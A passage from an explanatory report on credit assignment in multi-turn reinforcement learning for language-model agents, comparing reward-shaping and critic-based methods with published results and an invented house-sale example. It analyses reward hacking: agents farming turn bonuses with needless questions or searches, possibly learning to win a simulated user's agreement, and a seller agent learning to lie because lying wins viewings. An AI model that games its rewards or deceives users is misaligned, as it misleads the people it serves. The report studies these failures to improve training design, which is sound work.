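PPO avoids the branching by using a critic for the comparison. The designer attaches each turn's reward to the last token of that turn. With the settings Wei and colleagues used, a message's advantage is the sum of the rewards still to come, minus the critic's prediction of that sum.

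For searches of up to four turns, a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, replaced the rules and had access to the correct answer. It was instructed to award 0.1 for a correctly formatted search and 0.3 for useful results, and to deduct 0.1 for every search made so far. The trained agent averaged 44.7% correct across seven sets of questions, compared with 43.2% for PPO with only the outcome reward and 42.9% with merged rewards. These differences are small, and the merged figure comes from another paper that used different intermediate rewards, so it is weak evidence about the effect of reward timing. The gap was larger in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where the agent solved 65.6% of puzzles with turn-by-turn rewards, 50.8% with merged rewards and 38.3% with the outcome reward alone.

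Without the deduction for searching, the agent used too many turns or used them erratically, probably because three useful searches would earn 1.2 in total under the judge's instructions, more than the 1 for a correct answer. With the deduction, they earn $0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6$. Tripling the deduction also made results worse, probably because a second useful search then lowers the agent's reward by 0.2, even on questions that need two searches.

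A judge scoring open conversation rarely has a reference answer to compare against. Zhang classifies judges' scores as proxies for a turn's contribution unless someone has calibrated them, for example by continuing the conversation from that turn to see how it ends.

### Sales manners and sales

*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with a business result. Its method, Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment (DuCA), trains a sales agent at Meituan against simulated customers.

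The turn reward peaks at 1 for a message of 30 tokens and falls smoothly for shorter and longer ones. To stop the agent from collecting this reward with stock phrases, a gate replaces it with −2 if the message repeats too much of itself or of the last three turns, or copies too closely from a library of sales scripts. The printed formula applies the −2 only when a message breaks both limits, although the description suggests that either is enough. At the end, a session reward adds points if a judge model finds that the customer intends to buy, and deducts points for prohibited terms and false promises.

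A critic with two outputs predicts the turn rewards and the session reward separately, which gives two advantages for each message. DuCA rescales each to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before adding them:

$$\hat A_t = w_{\text{turn}}\,\frac{A^{\text{turn}}_t - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} + w_{\text{session}}\,\frac{A^{\text{session}}_t - \mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}},$$

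with both weights set to 1. To see why, suppose the session advantages have a standard deviation of 10 and the turn advantages 1. If the algorithm adds them first and rescales the sum, the turn part shrinks to about a tenth of the session part, and the agent barely learns to stop repeating itself. Separate rescaling gives the two equal influence regardless of their units. A drawback is that it also magnifies trivial differences: once nearly all messages satisfy the rules, the small variations that remain still count as much as the sale.

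In simulation, the model trained with DuCA sold to 24.4% of customers, compared with 22.9% for GRPO and 22.2% for the model before reinforcement learning. Repetition between turns was 2.7% with DuCA and 15.3% with GRPO. But Yang and colleagues' ablations, which removed one part of the method at a time, suggest that separate normalisation accounts for little of the improvement.

| Version | Conversion | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
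|---|---|---|---|
| Full DuCA | 24.4% | 66.7 | 2.7% |
| Without separate normalisation | 24.1% | 64.1 | 1.7% |
| Trained on single turns | 21.6% | 60.1 | 41.8% |

Removing it lowered conversion by only 0.3 points and compliance by only 2.6 points, and repetition fell. The method is meant to keep large session rewards from outweighing the turn rewards, but if that were the problem, repetition should have risen. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues say that turn rewards outweigh the session reward, which fits the drop in repetition better. Training on whole conversations had a much larger effect.

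All of these sales are simulated. Simulated conversion rates correlated at 0.97 with real ones across 50 combinations of product category and customer type. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether one agent's lead over another would hold with real customers.

### The user's next reply as evidence

The user's reply can suggest how well the agent's last turn went. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use these replies in a method called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA). Their agents handle customer requests with software tools, so everything the agent writes or does between two user messages counts as one segment. A simulated user writes each reply and, in the same step, a label for what the reply does, which the agent never sees.

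A label that the user confirmed something, closed the conversation or supplied requested information scores $+1$. Asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing their mind scores $-1$, and a vague reply scores 0. FACA compares this score with those of other rollouts at the same turn and adds the result to the outcome advantage:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \hat A^{\text{outcome}}_i + w\, \hat A^{\text{reaction}}_{i,t}, \qquad w = 0.5.$$

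A check of the final database determines the outcome. Each reaction affects only the segment just before it, and the method needs no critic, separate judge or extra rollouts. The comparison between conversations at the same turn is rough, because two of them may have reached quite different stages by turn 5.

In the invented house sale, asking what the buyer wants a garage for would earn $+1$, because the buyer's answer about bicycles counts as requested information. But the lie about the garage would probably earn $+1$ too, because a buyer who believes it will be pleased. The honest admission may well draw an objection.

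Zhao and colleagues trained three agents per method at each of two model sizes. Average success across nine sets of tasks rose from 34.7% with outcome-only GRPO to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Much of the gain comes from the two telecom sets, where the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. Without those two sets, the average gain is 2.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

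Telecom users carry out steps on their own phones, so they often say in their next message whether the agent's instruction worked. In airline and retail tasks, much of the work happens in databases that the user can't see. Zhao and colleagues argue that users' reactions help when they reveal a consequence of the last segment, which fits the results well. None of the reinforcement learning used telecom tasks, so the agents must have carried the skill over from airline and retail conversations.

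A further experiment with the smaller model, with one training run per condition, tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered.

| Reaction signal | Average success |
|---|---|
| Correct, weight 0.5 | 39.4% |
| Correct, weight 0.1 | 36.8% |
| None (outcome only) | 34.7% |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9% |
| Random sign | 32.7% |
| Reversed | 15.1% |

Shifted and random reactions did slightly worse than none, so extra variation between turns isn't enough. The experiment can't show how the method would work with real people, who don't label their own replies. During a training run, the share of positive reactions rose from 70% to 83%. The agent may have become more helpful, or better at getting this simulated user to agree with it.

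### Turn rewards learned from outcomes

A designer who has only outcome scores can train a model to infer turn rewards from them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the agent. Each turn's score is the log-ratio between this model and a fixed reference, summed over the turn's tokens:

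$$S_t = \beta \sum_{j} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{t,j} \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{t,j} \mid \text{text so far})}.$$

Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until the total score over all turns predicts the outcome. Turns typical of successful conversations therefore get high scores. Norm-ITPO, the version that worked best overall, uses the scores only to divide the outcome reward among the turns, so their shares always add up to it.

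On maths tutoring with a method similar to GRPO, Norm-ITPO reached 32.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 29.1% when every turn received the full outcome, 28.9% when a judge model divided the outcome among the turns, and 30.0% when it was divided at random, so differences of about a point mean little. Human experts also picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58, compared with 16 expected by chance. The judge used in training was a much smaller model, so a stronger and more expensive judge might have done better.

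### Paying for polite questions

Suppose a designer wants the invented seller to be attentive and gives it a bonus for every polite question. The seller could offer a viewing now, with a 60% chance of success. Each question it asks before that carries a 10% risk that the buyer loses patience and leaves.

| Polite questions planned before the offer (invented) | Chance of a viewing | Expected reward, bonus of 0.1 | Expected reward, bonus of 0.05 |
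|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.86 | 0.53 |

Each question lowers the chance of a viewing by $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$, so the break-even bonus is 0.06. With a bonus of 0.1, the seller does best by asking questions until the buyer leaves, and it never offers a viewing. With a bonus of 0.05, it should make the offer at once. If the simulated buyer never leaves, questions carry no risk, and any positive bonus makes the conversation run to its limit.

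*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, describes the general problem that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes. Giving a bonus only once, for reaching a milestone, stops it from accumulating but can still change which conversation scores best.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward. They also found a form that is safe. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, any function that gives a number to each state, and pays the agent for changes in it:

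$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over a whole conversation, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F_t = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

If the potential is zero whenever a conversation ends, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The agent can't affect that, because it depends only on the starting point. The same cancellation from any later turn gives

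$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad A'(s,a) = A(s,a),$$

where the primes mark quantities with the added reward. Every message keeps its true advantage, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too.)

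The potential must drop to zero when the conversation ends, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose the invented seller's potential is 0.1 times the number of polite questions so far. Each question then earns 0.1, as before. When the conversation ends, the drop to zero subtracts everything the questions earned, so ten questions earn no more than none. If the designer forgets the drop, the seller keeps that reward and the original problem returns.

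*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing users' emotions, rewards each turn with the change in a simulated user's emotion and relationship to the agent. Without discounting, such changes sum to the final state minus the initial one, so they reward the agent for how the user feels at the end, unless the last turn's reward subtracts the final state. This may suit an emotional support agent, but it adds a new goal for an agent that should be resolving a complaint.

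According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), a potential can depend on the entire dialogue history, provided that it uses the same discount factor as the return. It can even change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Judge models fit this scheme well. The judge rates how promising the conversation looks after each turn, and the agent receives only the change in that rating. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses language-model feedback as a potential in this way.

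The most useful potential is the value itself. With it, the reward for each of the invented seller's answers about the garage is exactly that answer's advantage, and it arrives at turn 2 rather than as part of the final result. A poor potential can add noise and slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. For the same reason, no potential can make the seller honest if lying is the best way to get a viewing.

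The theorem covers rewards that go into the return. Group normalisation, as in MT-GRPO, can prevent the cancellation by dividing different turns' rewards by different amounts. *PGPO* (2026) converts potential differences directly into an advantage signal, so the theorem's guarantee does not automatically apply.

### Keeping turn rewards in check

The turn rewards in MT-GRPO, DuCA and FACA don't have this form, and Zhao and colleagues say that theirs changes the training signal on purpose. Other forms can be useful in practice because a potential can only help the agent find what the task reward already favours, while a designer may want brevity or compliance for its own sake. The theorem implies only that other bonuses *may* change the best policy, so some could do little harm.

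DuCA's gate protects against tricks that the designers foresaw, such as repeating a script of the right length, but not against ones they missed. Small weights are a more general protection. Zhao and colleagues capped theirs at 0.5 so that a biased simulator couldn't dominate training, and the reaction part made up roughly a third of the total size of the advantages. But the polite questions show that even a small weight can be too large when another turn puts little at risk.

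Most of the protection comes from tying turn rewards to the outcome. Wei and colleagues also tried splitting conversations into single turns and training on each separately, so a search earned its own score but no credit for the answer it led to. Those agents often collected high turn rewards and gave wrong answers. They averaged 29.3% correct, compared with 44.7% when the same kind of rewards counted within whole conversations. But the outcome can't correct a turn reward when both favour the same bad behaviour, as in the invented house sale, where the buyer's pleased reaction and the viewing both reward the lie.

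## Estimating what each turn contributed to the outcome

A designer can also keep the reward as a single score at the end of the conversation. The training algorithm then estimates how much each message raised or lowered the expected score, and uses that estimate as the message's advantage.

Estimating each turn's contribution doesn't give the agent a new goal. A bonus for polite questions can lead the agent to ask questions that lose the sale, but a correct estimate credits a question with exactly what it adds to the chance of a viewing. Correct estimates are hard to get because a message's advantage depends on how the conversation would have gone after a different message, and a transcript shows only what happened. Some methods train a critic to predict the final score, sometimes from information that the agent doesn't have. Others generate or search for alternative continuations and compare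 how they end.

### Value from turn to turn

Suppose an accurate critic follows one of the invented seller's conversations, which ends in a viewing.

| Seller's message (invented) | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describes the size truthfully | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2. Lies about the garage | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 3. Chats about the street | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4. Proposes a time, and the buyer accepts | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |

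The changes add up to 0.5, which is the final score of 1 minus the initial value of 0.5. This holds for any critic that starts at 0.5, because the predictions in between cancel. A poor critic that put the value after the lie at 0.5 would assign −0.1 to the lie and +0.3 to the chat about the street, with the same total. So a correct total doesn't show that the credit went to the right turns.

Each change also reflects chance in the buyer's reply. At turn 4, 80% of buyers accept, a change of +0.2, and 20% refuse, a change of −0.8. The weighted average is zero, so the seller's last message may have contributed nothing. At turn 2, averaging over the buyers' replies gives the advantages from the original example: +0.2 for the lie, 0 for the evasion and −0.1 for the admission.

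Of these three answers, the lie wins the most viewings, so accurate credit for viewings reinforces it in particular. The seller would eventually learn to lie with equal credit too, but it learns sooner with better estimates.

Real critics make errors, so a designer has to decide how far to rely on them. The usual tool in PPO is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the change at each turn and adds later changes with shrinking weights:

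$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the lie gets 0.2 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.36 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 0.4 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the later predictions cancel, leaving the final score minus the value at turn 2. Errors in the critic then can't bias the average update, but the estimate includes all the noise from later turns. A low $\lambda$ reduces that noise but lets the critic's errors bias the policy's updates.

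### One prediction per turn

Most implementations of PPO for language models run this calculation over tokens. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, moved the critic to whole turns and left the policy at the level of tokens. The critic has two parts, $Q$ and $V$, and training minimises the error of each:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s'))^2\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal D,\; a \sim \pi}\big[(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

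Here $\mathcal D$ holds all past conversations, $s'$ is the state after the user's reply, and the bars mark older copies of the models, updated slowly to keep training stable. The first term trains the prediction for a message to match the prediction for the following turn, so information about the ending spreads backwards turn by turn. The second term trains $V$ to match the average of $Q$ over messages sampled from the current policy.

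The policy then learns much as it would in single-reply RLHF, except that the score for a reply is its estimated advantage, $Q - V$, instead of a reward model's output. Every token in the reply gets this score. This step doesn't need a user, because the policy generates new replies to stored histories and the critic scores them.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the error bound for a token-level critic's advantages is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a message. For 64 tokens and $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor is about 7.6. Since the result compares upper bounds, the actual difference may be smaller.

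The ArCHer paper's dialogue tests were guessing games. In Twenty Questions, the agent tries to identify one of 157 hidden words, and a small language model answers yes, no or "invalid question". The agent loses one point for each step without a correct guess. The agent was GPT-2, with roughly 100 million parameters. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. In Guess My City, where the answers are free-form, ArCHer also outperformed every method it was compared with.

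The hundredfold saving reflects data reuse as well as better credit assignment, because ArCHer keeps learning from old conversations while PPO discards them after each round. An older method, CHAI, also has a turn-level critic and reuses old data, but it uses the critic only to choose among five replies from a fixed policy. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended up worse, which suggests that training the policy accounts for part of ArCHer's final lead.

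A critic's errors can do damage when the agent has to learn entirely from stored conversations. With no new conversations to correct it, the critic can overrate messages unlike any in the data, and the policy then learns to write them. In an experiment with Twenty Questions, a version that maximised the critic's scores directly got −20, the lowest possible return, while plain imitation of the same data got −16.8. A version that kept the policy close to the stored conversations got −14.1.

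In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to PPO, using fresh conversations in every round. Their critic makes one prediction after each message from outside, and the agent's whole reply counts as one action. They argue that a token-level critic is harder to train because it has to cover two very different kinds of step. Each step within a reply adds one token, but the step between replies adds a whole block of text the agent didn't write.

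Treating each turn as one step also makes it practical to set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ below 1. A factor of 0.99 per step leaves 96% of the reward after four turns, but only 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore had to fix both parameters at 1 for token-level PPO, while Turn-PPO worked well with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$.

In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a described product, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. Neither task is dialogue. The figures are average rewards, on a different scale for each task.

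| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's gains over token-level PPO are small in the shopping task and substantial in the Sokoban puzzle. They may not all come from the critic, because Turn-PPO also clips whole replies rather than individual tokens. If an update makes each of 200 tokens 1% more likely, each token stays well within PPO's usual 20% limit, but the whole reply becomes about 7.3 times as likely and exceeds it. Turn-PPO clipped far more often in Sokoban, which could explain part of its stability.

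### Credit within a message

Turn-PPO gives the same advantage to every token in a reply, although one reply can contain a greeting, a lie and an offer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate credit at both levels. Their critic has one output that predicts value before each reply and another that predicts it before each token. GAE turns these into two sets of advantages, which VETTA combines for token $j$ of turn $t$ as

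$$\hat A_{t,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_t + \alpha\,\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{t,j} - \text{mean}_j\, A^{\text{tok}}_{t,j}\big).$$

The bracketed term averages to zero over the reply, so the turn advantage alone determines the reply's total credit. The token part only redistributes that credit among the reply's tokens.

In the invented lie, we can treat the greeting, the claim about the garage and the closing question as one token each. If their token advantages are 0, 0.3 and 0, the mean is 0.1 and the differences from it are −0.1, +0.2 and −0.1. With a turn advantage of +0.2 and $\alpha = 1$, the final advantages are +0.1, +0.4 and +0.1, so the seller now learns mainly from the false claim.

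Chen and colleagues tested VETTA on household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), online shopping, simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and Sokoban, none of which involves conversation with a person.

| Task and model | VETTA, success | Best critic at a single level, success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 94.3% (turns) |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 74.8% (tokens) |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.2% | 50.7% (turns) |
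| Sokoban with sparse rewards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 78.1% (turns) |

Except in Sokoban, the leads are under two points. Chen and colleagues calculated their error margins by repeatedly sampling answers from the same trained model, so the margins don't show how much a second training run would differ. They also used different values of $\alpha$ for different tasks, from 0.25 to 3. VETTA's more consistent advantage is that it did well on every task, while the turn-level and token-level critics each fell behind on some.

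On WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues also varied how turn and token advantages are combined. VETTA succeeded 72.8% of the time. When the token advantages were added without subtracting their mean, success fell to 55.0%, worse than either level alone with the same critic, probably because credit for the whole reply was then counted twice. The best version with turn advantages alone reached 68.0%, so the token level contributed about five points.

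The critic could be much smaller than the policy. Keeping only the first two of the critic's 28 layers cut the time spent on it by about 87% in ALFWorld and 91% in WebShop, and the agent succeeded more often than with all 28. At least on these tasks, avoiding the compute needed for a second large model is a weaker reason to use GRPO than it seemed.

### A critic with the answer in front of it

A critic that reads only the conversation must infer the same hidden facts as the agent, but the designer often has those facts during training. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives them to the critic but not to the agent.

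ColBench is a set of collaboration tasks in which an agent has to find out what a user, simulated by a language model, wants. In the programming tasks, the user roughly describes a Python function. The agent has up to ten rounds to ask about the details, and the simulator answers from reference code that the agent never sees. Ten hidden unit tests then determine whether the function works. In the design tasks, the agent writes a web page, the simulator describes how it differs from a reference page, and the score is the similarity between the two pages. Llama-3.1-8B solved 6.9% of the programming tasks when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could talk to the user first.

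The SWEET-RL critic is a language model that reads the reference solution $c$ along with the conversation. It scores a message of $L$ tokens by how much more likely that message is under the critic than under a frozen copy of the original model:

$$A_\theta(s_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}.$$

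Training takes two conversations about the same task, one with a higher score ($+$) and one with a lower score ($-$), and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^-, a_t^-, c)\Big).$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the turns' scores, as with the implicit turn rewards of Wang and colleagues. The critic learns how to divide credit among the turns from patterns across many pairs. For example, if questions about edge cases occur mostly in successful conversations, the critic gives them high scores.

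SWEET-RL trains the agent using stored conversations. At each turn, the policy generates 16 candidate replies and the critic ranks them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse texts, then trains the policy to favour replies from the top half over those from the bottom half.

In the invented house sale, $c$ could be a note that the buyer needs somewhere to keep bicycles. A critic with the note can predict at turn 2 that asking this buyer what the garage is for will help, while a critic without it has to average over everyone who asks about garages. The seller can't exploit the note, because a guess that happens to suit this buyer will fail with others. The extra information doesn't make the critic reward honesty, since a critic with the floor plan would still credit the lie with the viewings it wins.

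All the results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on the programming tasks.

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on pairs of whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL with a critic that outputs a single number | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |

Without the hidden information (last row), turn-level credit did worse than DPO, which compares whole conversations and uses no critic. The six-point gain over DPO therefore depends on giving the critic that information. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues also found that SWEET-RL needs a lot of data to train its critic. With 3,000 conversations instead of 15,000, it fell behind DPO.

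SWEET-RL had a similar gain on the other half of ColBench, which tests web page design. Its pages were closer to the reference than GPT-4o's in 48.2% of cases, compared with 42.8% for DPO. With Llama-3.1-70B as the agent, SWEET-RL succeeded on 45.6% of programming tasks and DPO on 41.8%.

Dividing by $L$ turned out to be essential. When Zhou, Jiang and colleagues left this step out, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

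### Playing out two endings

A simulated user allows a conversation to restart from an earlier point with a different message. REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues designed partly to remove the mismatch between logged and self-generated histories, uses such resets instead of a critic. The current policy talks to the simulated user until a randomly chosen turn, writes two different messages there, $a$ and $a'$, and continues the conversation from each to the end. The difference between the two final scores, $R - R'$, is a noisy but unbiased estimate of $Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$.

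For the invented seller at turn 2, suppose the two messages are the lie, which leads to a viewing with probability 0.8, and the admission, which does so with probability 0.5. In 40% of such pairs only the lie leads to a viewing, in 10% only the admission does, and the other half are ties. The average difference is $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$, which equals the difference between the two probabilities, $0.8 - 0.5$.

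REFUEL doesn't need the two $Q$ values separately because of the form of the policy update. If the policy may move only a limited distance in each round, the best new policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

$Z(s)$ is a sum over every possible message, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both messages, so it disappears when the logarithm of one probability ratio is subtracted from that of the other. REFUEL therefore chooses the policy that minimises

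$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\pi_k(a' \mid s)}\Big) - (R - R')\right)^2\right].$$

With $\eta = 1$, the invented seller's odds of lying rather than admitting rise from 0.5 to $0.5 \times e^{0.3} \approx 0.67$ in one round.

Both endings share the same history, so turns before the chosen one don't affect the difference between them. Later turns still add noise, so the 0.1 gap between evading and admitting reaches twice its standard error only with about 200 continuations of each message.

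Gao, Zhan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B this way, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B playing the user and a separate reward model scoring each finished conversation. Of these tests, this one is closest to ordinary chat. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the 8B model without this training, using 500 prompts and five-turn conversations. The baselines use REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends.

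| Win rate against the untrained 8B model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| REBEL on fresh histories, last turn only | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL on logged histories, any turn played to the end | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

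The two REBEL rows each have one of REFUEL's ingredients, and combining the two added about 2.4 points. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so this gain is modest evidence that the combination helps. Gao, Zhan and colleagues stress that their 8B model beat the 70B model in long conversations. It did so at turns 4 and 5, but the 70B model was well ahead at the start and on average.

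### Looking for conversations that reached the same point

Resets require extra conversations. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on GiGPO, a method that needs only the rollouts GRPO already generates. GiGPO searches a group of rollouts for moments when two or more agents were in exactly the same state, such as the same page of an online shop. It then compares how well each agent did from there and adds this to the usual comparison of final scores.

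Exact matches are often missing, and an agent in a state that nobody else reached has nothing to compare itself with. Fang and colleagues' version, ProxMO, replaces matching with a weighted average. For turn $t$ of rollout $i$, the baseline is

$$B_{i,t} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, G_{j,t}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\text{sim}(s_{i,t},\, s_{j,t})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\text{sim}(s_{i,t},\, s_{k,t})/\tau}},$$

where $G_{j,t}$ is rollout $j$'s return from turn $t$ onward, sim measures how many distinctive words two states share, and $\tau = 0.1$ makes close matches count far more than distant ones. The turn's advantage is $G_{i,t} - B_{i,t}$, added to the advantage for the whole rollout.

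As printed, the sum includes rollout $i$ itself, whose similarity to itself is 1. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight each have a similarity of 0.5, the rollout's own return makes up about 95% of its baseline. A turn without close matches would then get almost no credit of its own, and its training signal would come mostly from the score for the whole rollout.

Both methods did well on household chores and shopping, averaged over three random seeds.

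| Success | GRPO | GiGPO | ProxMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.2% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.2% | 74.8% | 76.5% |

ProxMO took only about 1% longer to train than GRPO. Its second component strengthens the credit for rare successes and weakens the blame for rare failures. With the settings that Fang and colleagues chose, the paper's formula for this component can't change any advantage by more than about 2.3%. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing the component lowered success on every kind of household task, so either the code differs from the formula or part of the drop was chance.

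This report has no dialogue results for either method, and both are poorly suited to conversation because two buyers rarely produce the same transcript after the first turn, whereas a shop's pages recur. Matching transcripts by how many words they share doesn't solve this. "There is a garage" and "there is no garage" have nearly the same words, but in the invented example the seller's value is 0.8 after the first and 0.5 after the second.

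### When the user can't be reset

Zhang explains when such a comparison measures a message's effect. The effect is the expected result after the actual message $a$ minus the expected result after a specified alternative $a'$, where both start from the same state and everything afterwards follows the same rules. Its size depends on the alternative. The invented lie is worth $+0.2$ compared with evading and $+0.3$ compared with admitting. The effect also depends on who continues the conversation, since asking about the garage is useful only to a seller who will then mention the cellar.

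A designer can estimate the effect of sending one message instead of another by restoring the same state, trying both messages, and keeping the rules for continuing and scoring the same. The average difference in score is then an unbiased estimate of the effect. The state includes everything that influences the result, even if it isn't in the text. For a simulated buyer, this means restoring the profile in its prompt as well as the conversation. For an agent that makes bookings, it also means restoring the database. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical continuations to see how much they vary before interpreting a difference between two messages.

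Transcripts alone may not reveal even whether a message helped or hurt. The human seller from the first section can tell whether a garage matters from the buyer's voice, which a transcript doesn't record. If half the buyers care about a garage, the transcripts would be identical whether the message helped or hurt.

| Buyer (invented) | What the seller does | Observed result | Other answer, world 1 | Other answer, world 2 |
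|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about a garage | Evades | Viewing | Admitting loses the viewing | Admitting also wins it |
| Doesn't care | Admits | Viewing | Evading also wins it | Evading loses the viewing |

In world 1, evading would win every buyer and admitting would win half of them, so the effect of evading is $+\tfrac12$. In world 2, evading would win half and admitting would win all, so the effect is $-\tfrac12$. The last two columns never appear in the logs. A critic trained on those logs would still produce an estimate, and no one could tell from the data if it was wrong.

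A buyer can't go back to turn 2 and forget the answer they heard. Showing the transcript to another buyer restores the conversation but not the first buyer's needs, mood or beliefs. Resetting a simulated user avoids this problem, but it measures a turn's effect on the simulated user rather than on a real one.

With real people, a designer has to compare different conversations, which Zhang says requires two conditions. Among conversations with the same relevant state, the choice of message must be unrelated to how each conversation would have turned out with either message, and both messages must have some chance of being sent. The human seller breaks the first condition, but an agent that reads only the transcript and picks its message partly at random satisfies both. Such an agent in effect runs a small experiment at every turn, as the telephone guide NJFun did with its random choices.

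Such an experiment measures the average effect over people with the same history, not the effect on any one of them. In free conversation, a critic has to make up for missing data by generalising from similar histories. Zhang treats the critic's output, like a judge model's score, as a proxy until someone calibrates it. The critic's practical advantage over GRPO and REFUEL here is that it can learn from a single conversation per customer.

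The second condition gets harder to satisfy as training goes on. At first the invented seller admits the truth 40% of the time, so 500 conversations that reach the question about the garage contain about 200 admissions. If training lowers that rate to 1%, it takes about 20,000 such conversations to collect 200 admissions. As the rate falls, the estimate of how well honesty works is based on less evidence.

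## When finer credit assignment helps

Most papers that propose a credit-assignment method report an experiment in which it beats GRPO. This doesn't show that finer credit caused the improvement, because the new method often also uses more conversations, information or tuning. Zhang asks whether a designer with a fixed computing budget should generate more rollouts with one score each, or fewer rollouts with more precise credit. Zhang says no paper has answered this systematically.

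### What a fair comparison needs

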